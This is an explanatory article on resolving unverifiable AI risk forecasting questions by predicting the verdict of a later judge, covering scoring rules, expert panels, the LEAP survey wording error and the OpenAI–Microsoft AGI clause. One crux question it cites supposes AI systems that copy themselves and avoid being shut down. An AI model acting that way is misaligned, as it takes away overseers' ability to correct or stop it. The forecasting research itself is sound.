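# Resolving unverifiable AI risk questions by appeal to future judgment

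## Why some AI risk questions cannot be settled by observation

Resolution by future judgment is a way to settle forecasting questions that no observable event will ever answer. Forecasters predict what a chosen judge will conclude at a later date, and the judge's conclusion is used as the answer. The judge may be a panel of experts, a team that looks back over the period, a group of better-informed forecasters or a future artificial intelligence (AI) system. People who study the risks of advanced AI are interested in the method because many of their questions are of this kind. For example, no later record of events will show whether a safety measure prevented a disaster, or whether a year in which nothing went wrong was nonetheless dangerous.

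### Forecasts, resolution and scoring

A forecasting question comes with a set of possible answers, a date, and criteria for deciding which answer is right. Forecasters put a probability on each answer. When the date arrives, somebody resolves the question by checking the criteria against the facts and declaring the answer. Nobody can score the forecasts or pay the bets until the question is resolved.

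A common score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that a new AI model has a 70% chance of passing some test. If she reports 0.7, she will score 0.09 if the model passes and 0.49 if it fails, so her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 or retreating to 0.5 would worsen her expected score to 0.25. A scoring formula is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, as she does here with 0.7. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses the Brier score partly for this reason. An agent can raise its trading profits by betting more or timing its bets well, but neither improves its Brier score.

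Proper scoring rules need an outcome to score forecasts against. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honest reports that nobody can check, and concluded that proper scoring rules are superior whenever the truth is available. Under a proper rule, a forecaster who cares only about her average payoff does best by reporting honestly, whatever anyone else reports. This holds even if the outcome only has some chance of becoming known. For example, if ten scientific studies await replication and a laboratory might repeat one of them, forecasters can still be rewarded for honest forecasts about all ten. Scoring rules can therefore still be used when a check is expensive or unlikely. The serious problem arises when there is no chance of a check, or when the reward will be worthless by the time it comes.

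### Questions that no event will answer

Lehmann sorts the cases by who has access to the information, and when. Short-term forecasts are easy because the person asking will soon see the outcome. In other cases the evidence once existed but is gone, as when a detective has only eyewitnesses to rely on. The AI equivalent would be an incident whose logs a company has deleted. A broader class covers information that the person asking will never observe. It includes the effects of policies, because nobody sees what the rejected option would have done, and forecasts so long-range that the people asking may not live to see the result. The last class is events that make the reward meaningless when they occur.

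Sorting questions by access to information is a good start, but a slightly finer division is useful for AI risk, because the reason observation cannot settle a question also limits what a later judge could add.

Counterfactual questions are the clearest case. Suppose a company holds back a model for fear that criminals would use it to attack hospitals, and no such attacks follow. The decision may have prevented them, or nobody may have been going to attack, and the absence of attacks is consistent with both explanations. Forecasts under alternative scenarios have the same problem. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods and applies them to policy, asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters, about such scenarios. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that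 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert gave a 2% chance that by 2100 an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. If progress is rapid, the figure was 10%. Progress cannot be both slow and rapid, so no outcome can confirm the fivefold difference, which is the number a policymaker would most like to have.

It is also hard to determine the true probability of something that did not happen. An expert who put the risk of an AI catastrophe in 2025 at 5% and another who put it at 0.01% both expected a year without one, and such a year is only about 1.05 times as likely on the lower estimate as on the higher one. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities by pooling thousands of similar days, but there is no comparable set of similar years for AI.

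It is also unclear what the true number would measure. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the example of a die with a star on one face and possibly on three others. One in six is a reasonable figure for how confident to be that a star will come up, and four in six is a reasonable answer to whether a star could come up. The analysis holds that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness. If so, the "true" risk in 2025 depends on what information the person estimating it is allowed to use. A judge in 2040 will know things that nobody knew in 2025, so a question about past risk has to specify whose information counts.

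Lehmann's scheme does not cover questions of degree and definition, because the difficulty there is not access to evidence. Two researchers can read the same test results and transcripts and still disagree about whether a model is "aligned" with its developers' intentions, or whether AI has "transformed" the economy. More evidence may not help, because they disagree about where a word stops applying. A judge who decides the question is partly choosing that boundary.

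Evaluating a research agenda raises several of these problems at once. Suppose someone asks in 2035 whether interpretability research, the attempt to read a neural network's reasoning from its internal workings, was worth what funders spent on it. The answer depends on what the same people would otherwise have discovered, and on how to weigh a partial insight against a failed product. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, discuss similar judgments, including which explanations are insightful, which policies deserve a trial and which forecasting questions will prove most informative. They accept that some of these have no objective resolution. They also describe a trade-off between rigor and relevance throughout the field, since questions with clear answers are often of doubtful importance and the most policy-relevant ones may take decades to resolve.

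Extinction is different again, because the fact would be perfectly definite. Nobody would be left to pay or to collect. Lehmann compares it to asking employees for the chance that their firm will go bankrupt next quarter, with payment due after the quarter ends. An employee who will see the money only if the firm survives should report zero, whatever she believes. The Brier score gives the same result. In every world where a forecaster of human extinction receives her score, the outcome was no, so her score is the square of whatever she reported, and the best report is 0. (Looking back has a matching problem, since only survivors can serve as judges.)

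### How far nearer questions help

If the main question has no usable resolution, people might still settle it by arguing, or by watching for earlier events that bear on it. The Forecasting Research Institute tried both in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments), and eleven were domain experts who were worried about AI. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in March 2024, reports that over eight weeks the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%.

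Even that small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the stalemate, because each side could summarize the other's arguments well. The groups were small and hand-picked (staff of the study's funder had suggested many of the concerned experts), so the percentages represent only the participants. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar lack of convergence in an earlier and larger tournament, held in 2022. Specialists and superforecasters had four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, and neither side materially changed the other's views.

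The disputed event was an existential catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute counted both extinction and "unrecoverable collapse" as existential catastrophes, and defined the latter as world output staying below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Confirming such a collapse by observation would therefore take at least a million years.

So the participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled sooner and whose answers would change their minds about the distant one. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.48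 percentage points, a reduction of about 5%.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a systematic way to search for better questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for a chain of plausible events that would raise or lower their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the results into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much they would revise their extinction estimate if it did or did not happen. The researchers used these answers to compute each question's value of information, which measures how much, on average, a forecaster's belief would change after learning the answer. A question scores low if its event is very unlikely, even if the event would greatly change the forecaster's belief, or if its event is likely but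 would not change that belief.

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = .025). But the absolute values were small. The best platform question would resolve 0.28% of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction, and the best interview question due by 2030 would resolve 3.55%. That interview question concerned AI systems that shut people out of ordinary life on a large scale, for instance by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for more than a year. The factor of nine is rough because there were only eight raters, some of whom gave snap judgments in a minute or less. The platform questions are also easy to beat, because platforms don't choose them as indicators of something else. Finally, the measure records how people expect to change their minds,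 and nobody can check whether they will until the questions resolve.

Accuracy on short-term questions has not so far shown whose long-term forecasts to trust. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared them with the forecasts. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across all the resolved questions, however, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about existential risk. Those questions covered climate, nuclear weapons and disease as well as AI, and looked only a few years ahead, so a correlation may still appear when the next batch resolves in 2030.

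Language models have not yet produced a supply of powerful cruxes. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) took 293 target questions from the prediction market Polymarket and asked eight models to propose related questions that would resolve sooner. It measured how much the target question's market price moved by comparing the average in the 24 hours before each proposed question resolved with the average in the 24 hours after. The leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline with random timing. Scores rose steeply with general ability (a correlation of 0.90), which is some reason to expect newer models to do better. But the test only works for target questions with a busy market and an eventual answer. Counterfactuals and past probabilities have no eventual answer, and a market on extinction could never pay the people who correctly bet on it.

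It is worth asking nearer-term questions and looking for better ones, but they leave most of the original uncertainty in place. They may not help with a counterfactual about the past if every relevant event has already happened.

### From the fact to the verdict

In the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk in the coming years. The Forecasting Research Institute suspected that participants expected people whose reasoning they trusted to change their minds only if surprising new information came to light, and were not simply deferring to friends. If so, they were treating their peers' later judgment as evidence about the risk itself.

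A verdict question goes one step further by making the later judgment itself the thing to forecast. Some existing questions already do this, at least in part. One question in the conditional-trees study, on whether an aligned and highly general AI system will exist by 2070, includes surveys of expert opinion in its criteria. Another question, from the 2022 tournament, was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Nobody has to define general intelligence to resolve the question, because Bostrom's statement is an observable event, and forecasts of it can be scored with a proper scoring rule just as forecasts of an election result can.

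The price is that forecasters now have a reason to report the probability of the verdict, which is not the probability of the fact. The relation between the two is simple. Let *p* be the probability that the true answer is yes, and *q* the probability that the judge says yes. A yes verdict can come about in two ways. Either the true answer is yes and the judge recognizes it, which happens with probability *p* times the judge's hit rate *s*; or the true answer is no and the judge says yes anyway, which happens with probability (1 − *p*) times the false-alarm rate *f*. Adding them gives

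*q* = *p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*.

When an event has a middling probability, a good judge's errors change that probability only slightly. With a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a true probability of 50% becomes a 47.5% probability of a yes verdict. The relative error is much larger for rare events, which are the subject of most AI questions that people want to put to a judge. Suppose the true probability that a particular AI system came close to causing a catastrophe is 1%. The same judge says yes with probability 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.85%. In 10,000 such cases, the judge would correctly identify 90 of the 100 real near-catastrophes and wrongly say yes to 495 of the 9,900 harmless cases. About 85% of the yes verdicts would be false alarms, even though the judge is right about 95% of the time.

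A forecaster who understands all this should report 5.85%, and a reader who mistakes her answer for the risk itself will overstate the risk almost sixfold. The false alarms also shrink the differences between forecasts. The two final medians of the adversarial collaboration, 0.12% and 20%, differ by a factor of more than 160. If this judge could deliver a verdict on extinction, which nobody could, the corresponding reports would be 5.1% and 22%. A much more extreme skeptic, at 0.012%, would report 5.01%, and no realistic number of verdicts would distinguish that from 5.1%.

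It is possible to undo the distortion. Solving the equation for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*),

and with the figures above, (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5) returns the original 1%. But the correction needs both error rates, and for rare events it is extremely sensitive to one of them. If the hit rate is really 80% and not 90%, the answer moves only from 1% to 1.13%. If the false-alarm rate is really 4% and not 5%, the answer more than doubles, to 2.15%. At 5.5% it falls to 0.41%, and at 6% the formula returns a negative probability, a sure sign that one of the inputs is wrong.

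The direct way to measure a judge's false-alarm rate that precisely is to give the judge many cases whose true answer is no and count the mistakes. Estimating a 5% rate to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 such cases, but the reason for using a judge was that known answers were lacking. One can instead use similar questions that did resolve, assuming that the judge errs at the same rate on the ones that did not. That assumption is optimistic if the unresolvable questions are also harder.

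The formula also assumes that the forecasts themselves do not affect the verdict. Della Penna (2026) states in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, a theoretical study of payment for advice, that a report may serve as evidence for a decision but "must not write its own answer key." A judge who reads the forecasts before ruling may lean toward them, in which case the forecasters are partly predicting their own influence. A similar problem arises when organizers use no separate judge and pay forecasters for agreeing with one another.

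Not every question has a *p*, a probability that the true answer is yes. Whether a safeguard prevented a disaster does have a true answer, even if nobody will ever know it. The size of a past risk is a number, so a question about it must first be rephrased as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the chance of catastrophe in 2025 was above 1% given what experts knew that year. A question of definition may have no correct answer apart from how competent people use the word. If so, the only probability is *q*, the probability that the judge says yes, and it makes little sense to speak of the judge's false alarms.

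In the extreme case, a judge's hit rate equals the false-alarm rate. Then *q* equals *f* whatever the value of *p*, the denominator of the correction is zero, and the verdict carries no information about the fact. Even a careful, honest judge can be this uninformative. If a tribunal required proof before it would agree that a safeguard had prevented a disaster, and such proof was never available in that field, it would answer no every time. Forecasters could then get a perfect Brier score by predicting its rulings without learning anything about safeguards.

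## Expert panels that give a verdict later

The most familiar kind of future judge is a group of experts who meet after the fact and vote. Their verdict depends on the whole procedure, including who sits on the panel, what the members read and how the organizers count the votes, so forecasters can predict it well only if the organizers settle the procedure before the forecasting starts.

### Setting up a panel

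In 2019 Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber, who ran a small company called Parallel Forecast, designed the AI Forecasting Resolution Council. This group of volunteer researchers would rule on hard questions about AI for any forecasting project that asked.

The plan was to start with at least five judges and perhaps expand to twenty, drawn from different organizations and different branches of AI. Judges needed a technical background (being a PhD student was enough) and some understanding of how a forecasting question's literal wording can differ from its intent. Their names were public, which helps forecasters predict their verdicts. One drawback of using experts is that the people who know most about a safeguard often built it, and would like to conclude that it prevented a disaster.

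The organizers also have to set the wording of the question and the rules on evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a change of wording can shift the median estimate by decades. For evidence, the organizers must decide whether judges of a past risk may use what people learned later.

The Council's organizers planned to prepare reading material before each meeting. This saves the judges time but gives whoever selects the material some influence over the verdict. The organizers expected each judge to spend about three hours on a batch of questions, plus overheads, with a new batch roughly every quarter. Three hours is not long enough to work out what criminals would have done with an AI model that a company withheld. A forecaster should therefore predict what the panel will conclude in the time it has, even if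 a full inquiry would reach a different conclusion.

For yes-or-no questions the Council used a majority vote, and judges did not have to give reasons. The choice of voting rule changes a panel's error rates considerably. Take five judges who each have a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and who make their mistakes independently:

| Votes needed for a yes | Panel's hit rate | Panel's false-alarm rate |
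|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| Three of five | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| All five | 59.0% | below 0.001% |

The panel wrongly says yes in more than a fifth of harmless cases if a single yes is enough, and misses four real cases in ten if the vote must be unanimous. A majority rule makes few errors of either kind. Suppose again that the true probability of a near-catastrophe is 1%. One such judge says yes with probability 5.85%, but a majority of five says yes with probability 1.1%, so forecasting the panel's verdict is almost the same as forecasting whether a near-catastrophe occurred. This is a strong argument for a panel over a single judge, but it assumes that the judges err independently.

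An early verdict may miss evidence that is still confidential, but a long delay makes the reward too distant to motivate anybody. The Council asked its judges to sign a public pledge to answer on a date set in advance, which also stops organizers from waiting until expert opinion favors their view.

Some judges will die, retire or lose interest during a long wait. Organizers can name reserves, or appoint whoever holds a certain office instead of a particular person. The Council didn't limit its membership, since the organizers could draw lots to decide who would vote on each question. If the judges split evenly, the simplest remedy is to void the question, but that changes what a forecaster should report. Suppose she expects a clear yes with probability 20%, a clear no with probability 30% and a void question otherwise. She should report 40%, the probability of a yes if the question isn't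 voided. To avoid voiding it, organizers can instead record the share of yes votes as the answer, but forecasters are then predicting a vote share, which is easy to mistake for a probability.

### The Othello question

Lagerros and Goldhaber wanted the Council partly because strict resolution criteria can give the wrong answer even when the facts are plain. Suppose someone in 2000 chose superhuman play at the board game Othello, learned entirely from self-play, as a milestone of AI progress and predicted that it would be possible by 2020. The prediction looks right, because AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, could very plausibly have learned Othello too. But nobody had bothered to build a powerful Othello program this way, so on a strict reading the forecast failed. Although the question was supposed to be about technology, a good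 forecaster in 2000 would have had to think mainly about which games researchers would find interesting.

In the Council's counterfactual version, the question was whether it would seem more than 95% certain that someone trying in 2020, with the technology of the day and a limited budget, could have succeeded. No event could settle that, but a few AI researchers could probably agree on an answer within an hour.

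The organizers had similar plans for other awkward cases. If researchers abandoned one benchmark for another, judges could compare performance across the two. If a question mentioned "hard-coded domain knowledge", judges could decide what counted, and their ruling would go into a public dictionary for later cases. The most ambitious proposal, for value judgments, was to ask how plausible a named evaluator would find a research agenda in three years, instead of specifying the outcomes of a long list of experiments.

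They attached a condition to that last use, which applies to verdict questions generally. Forecasting the underlying matter should usually be easier and cheaper than forecasting the evaluator's opinions, because forecasters will put their effort wherever it earns the most. If the evaluator has praised the agenda for years and never changes her mind, a forecaster can read her old blog posts and ignore the research, and a funder will learn nothing new from his forecast. If her opinion depends on the evidence, he has to study the evidence too. Naming the evaluators publicly makes this condition harder to meet, because forecasters can then study them. Drawing the voters by lot helps, since any one evaluator's habits then matter less.

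It is unclear what became of the Council. The organizers described it as experimental and planned a first round of about a year. Later projects that needed a verdict on AI, including the 2022 tournament and the LEAP survey, used their own judges.

### Nick Bostrom as the judge

For its question about Nick Bostrom, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a panel of one. The question's title was "Nick Bostrom Affirms Existence of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and forecasters gave probabilities for three dates. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these medians:

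| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27 to 32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12 to 15) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

A single named judge avoids the problem of a split verdict but may die before ruling. Bostrom was born in 1973, yet the superforecasters put 54 percentage points of probability on the period from 2050 to 2100, when he would be between 77 and 127. Those answers make sense only if somebody else could rule in his place or if people will live much longer. Otherwise, the forecasters were thinking about AGI and forgot that Bostrom had to be alive to judge it.

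The organizers could not hold back the prizes until 2100 either, so for distant dates they used reciprocal scoring, which paid participants for predicting a separate group's forecasts of what Bostrom would say.

Many of the same people gave much lower numbers when the institute asked them about AGI directly. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to replace all human labor or would transform the world just as profoundly. The median was 25% among all experts and 20% among AI experts. A 13% chance of AGI by 2070 implies at most a 13% chance by 2050. To give a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, the superforecasters must have thought there was at least an 8.6% chance that he would affirm it if it didn't exist, even if he was certain to recognize real AGI.

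That need not be a mistake, because Bostrom may use the term for something less demanding than the full replacement of human labor. The comparison is also rough, because the later survey had 78 superforecasters instead of about 30, offered no reward for accuracy, and began in the month ChatGPT came out. Still, the gap is a good reason not to read a forecast of Bostrom's verdict as a forecast of AGI under someone else's definition.

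### A panel that exists only in a definition

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used a panel differently in a 2025 pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They wanted to know whether AI that automates AI research would triple the pace of AI progress. They measured progress by "effective compute", which combines gains from larger computers and better algorithms in one number. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The question was whether some two-year period before 2029 would bring as large a relative increase in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

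This requires a way to decide when two very different models perform equally well, and no single benchmark covers such a range. The definition therefore relies on what METR calls a "(theoretical) panel of experts", who would use benchmarks and other investigations to judge the models' relative economic value. The panel gives forecasters a shared idea of what the words mean, but their forecasts cannot be scored until someone appoints its members and they reach a verdict. Even as a definition it had limited success, since participants' written explanations suggested that some had understood the concepts differently.

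The median expert gave the threefold acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When the survey asked them to assume that AI systems were already outperforming human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the two medians were close, at 20.5% and 18%. When it asked them to assume instead that a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought the acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. With 18 participants this is weak evidence, but it suggests that people who disagree about AI may be more willing to accept a concrete test result than a panel's judgment.

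### The panel in the OpenAI–Microsoft contract

The best-known panel for an AI question had billions of dollars at stake. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. The programmer Simon Willison traces their attempts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is too vague for a contract. According to documents obtained by the news site The Information, the test in a 2023 agreement was whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. Accountants could check that more easily, but it has little to do with what most people mean by general intelligence.

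In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel ruled. Microsoft would have access to confidential research methods until the ruling or through 2030, whichever came first. Because only OpenAI could start the process, the panel could block a premature declaration but could do nothing if OpenAI delayed making one.

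That arrangement seems to have lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies stated that the definition and the process were unchanged. On April 27, 2026 they announced new terms. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026), and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive license to models and products through 2032. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read the terms the same way. The announcement does not mention the panel or the research methods to which its ruling also applied, so part of the arrangement may survive in the contract. But the large payments no longer depend on a verdict. Microsoft presented the change as adding certainty and predictability, and with this much at stake, both companies had an obvious reason to prefer a fixed date to a panel's opinion.

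### A vote share reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel acts as its own judge on some questions. In its first survey, in summer 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress through 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer without human help. The institute then asked them to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%.

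The institute's report first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to an online forum, noticed the problem, and the pseudonymous writer titotal explained it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* in December 2025. The report's main text, a footnote and the survey itself each described a different question, and titotal uses an example to distinguish the three.

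Take a forecaster who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If the question is simply how likely rapid progress is, she answers 23%, and this is what readers of the report would have assumed. The footnote described the probability that the panel would choose "rapid". Suppose she thinks that the panel has a 90% chance of doing so if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance if it is not. Her answer should then be

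0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.361,

or 36%. About 21 of those points come from correct verdicts and 15 from mistaken ones. The panel need not lean toward "rapid" for this to happen. If she thinks it has a 10% chance of being wrong in either direction, she should answer 28%.

The survey itself asked for a different quantity, the share of panelists who would choose an answer. Suppose the same forecaster, who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to do so if it is not. Her best single answer depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error it is the probability-weighted average, 36%. Under absolute error it is the median, 20%, because that outcome has a 77% chance. According to titotal, LEAP uses squared error. She would therefore predict a 36% vote share for "rapid", although the probability of a "rapid" verdict is 23%, since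 the panel's most common choice is always right in this example.

Under squared error, the best answer equals the probability that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". But that answer could reflect almost any belief about the chance of rapid progress, depending on how the experts expect panelists to vote. If they expected 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% otherwise, an average answer of 23% implies that they see about a 4% chance of rapid progress. If they kept the 90% figure but expected only 5% otherwise, the same answer implies a 21% chance.

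All this assumes that respondents worked out the best answer to the question, which titotal doubts. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading it. The general public also took the survey, and the institute left out another question, on students' use of AI, because so many people had misinterpreted it.

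The institute's researchers defended asking about the panel. They said people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and that without an agreed answer nobody could say who had forecast well. They also said they trust the panel more than any one member. Ezra Karger gave the example of a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob's own opinion is useless, but his prediction of how his peers will vote can still be useful, and the institute can reward him if he is right. Karger added that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that this error had no large effect on them.

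Titotal accepted that last point and agreed that some questions should be scoreable, but replied that a single number cannot separate a forecaster's view of AI from her view of the panel. Someone who gives a 50% chance of a "rapid" verdict may think that rapid progress is 50% likely and the panel is reliable, or that the panelists will answer at random. Titotal proposed asking separately for the probability of each scenario, the probability that the panel will choose it, and the share of panelists who will choose it if it happens. The first answer cannot be scored, but it shows readers what experts believe. The other two can be scored, which keeps the accountability the institute wanted.

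The institute corrected all three passages. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. This fixes the description, but nobody can find out which question each respondent had in mind. The result also needs the phrase "best matching", as the institute accepted, because a panelist who expects almost no progress has to choose "slow", a scenario that already includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher.

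### When most of the panel will agree that AGI exists

LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 included a clearer verdict question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists gave the probability that before 2100 more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, and the year they expect this to happen if it does. AGI here means a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also be able to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.

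The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave 80%. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

The answer is now the probability of a majority vote, which either happens or does not, so the confusion of 2025 should not recur. The 2050 figure assumes that the vote goes in favor at some point this century, so it does not mean that experts give AGI an even chance by 2050. If the chance of such a vote this century is 80%, the probability by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These numbers are approximate because they combine medians that may come from different people. The figures also describe when a majority will agree, which may be years after such a system appears, or before it if the panelists are easily impressed.

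The detailed definition leaves panelists who accept it less room to disagree about what the term means. However, a footnote to the institute's announcement paraphrases AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, which is a different standard from the 90th percentile. The institute planned LEAP's monthly surveys to run through 2028, so somebody will have to reconvene the panel to vote on the 2030 question, and keep one going for decades to settle the AGI question.

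### Judging only a sample

Good judges are expensive, and a panel might have time to study only five of a hundred hard questions in a year. Scoring rules still work when only some of the answers will become known, so the panel doesn't have to judge every question. The organizers can collect forecasts on all of them, then draw a few at random for the panel to judge and pay forecasters only on those, as long as nobody knows in advance which ones will be drawn.

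Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly when a random draw decides which questions the panel judges, because the draw multiplies every expected reward by the same number. Suppose a forecaster receives $10 × (1 − Brier score) and believes that a yes verdict has a 70% chance. She expects $7.90 if she reports 70%, and $7.50 if she exaggerates to 90%. If the panel will judge only 5% of the questions, those amounts fall to 39.5 cents and 37.5 cents. Honesty now earns her only two cents more, and careful research will seldom be worth the effort. To restore the original incentive, the organizers must divide the prize by the probability of judgment. With a 5% sample, the $10 prize becomes $200, and the expected payments return to $7.90 and $7.50. The organizers expect to spend as much on prizes as if the panel had judged every question, but they save the cost of 95% of the verdicts.

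The draw has to be random and take place after the forecasts are in. If organizers sent the panel only the questions on which forecasters disagreed most, a group of forecasters could avoid being judged by agreeing with one another. Large, rare prizes are also a problem for forecasters who dislike risk. Under this payment rule, they will move their reports toward 50%, where the payment is the same whatever the verdict, and they will move them further when more money is at stake. Spreading the rewards over many questions reduces this problem. However, sampling does not make the panel more accurate, and all hundred forecasts still predict what this panel would say, including any errors it tends to make.

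*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019) describes a small trial of the method. The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the factual claims in books. She chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of the Industrial Revolution, such as that Britain's legal climate favored industrialization more than continental Europe's did. She first thought about each claim for three minutes and recorded an estimate. Nineteen forecasters, mostly from communities interested in forecasting, then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. She picked eight of the claims at random and spent six hours in total researching them.

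The organizers wanted her to benefit from the forecasters' research without copying their conclusions, so they showed her the forecasters' sources and arguments with all probabilities and opinions removed. After reaching her own verdict, she could read everything and change her mind, but she never changed it. To test her consistency, she researched two of the claims for three more hours each and re-rated the others from her notes a week later, and her answers hardly changed.

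The forecasters' average prediction was good, scoring roughly the same as giving 70% to an event that happened. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about as badly as giving 5% to an event that happened, and so did a second group of forecasters, recruited from an online platform for paid piecework. The second group was at a disadvantage because its members did not know who the judge was and spent less time on the task. But the result fits the point that people forecasting a verdict need to know something about the judge.

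A prediction from the nineteen forecasters cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, mainly because their time is valuable too. The organizers calculated that each dollar spent on forecasters bought about 73% as much information as a dollar spent on her, so the forecasters supplied nearly nine-tenths as much information as she did. Sampling would not change this comparison, because the cost of forecasting grows with the number of questions. The method is worth using when the forecasters cost less than the judge, or when the judge's time can't be bought at all, as with the many questions about AI risk where people want the opinion of an expert in 2040.

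The trial was also a very easy test of sampling, because the judge looked at 80% of the claims and forecasters could expect nearly all of their work to count. Nobody compared the verdicts with an independent source of truth, so "accuracy" here means agreement with Van Nostrand. She had also read the forecasters' evidence, so they may have influenced the verdicts they were predicting. The organizers suggested asking forecasters in future trials for their own opinions as well as their predictions of the judge's verdicts, much as titotal later proposed for LEAP. A forecaster who can predict the judge accurately but still disagrees with her may know something she doesn't.

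### Why more judges may add little

A majority vote can correct mistakes made by a few judges, but not mistakes that all of them share. If five judges each have a 5% false-alarm rate and err independently, a majority will raise a false alarm in only 0.12% of harmless cases. Suppose instead that in 4% of harmless cases something misleads every judge, such as an alarming report that they have all read and that later proves wrong. In the other 96%, each judge errs independently about 1% of the time. Each judge's overall false-alarm rate is still 5%, but the panel's is now 4%, and adding more judges would not lower it. For a near-catastrophe with a true probability of 1%, the probability of a yes verdict rises from 1.1% to about 5%.

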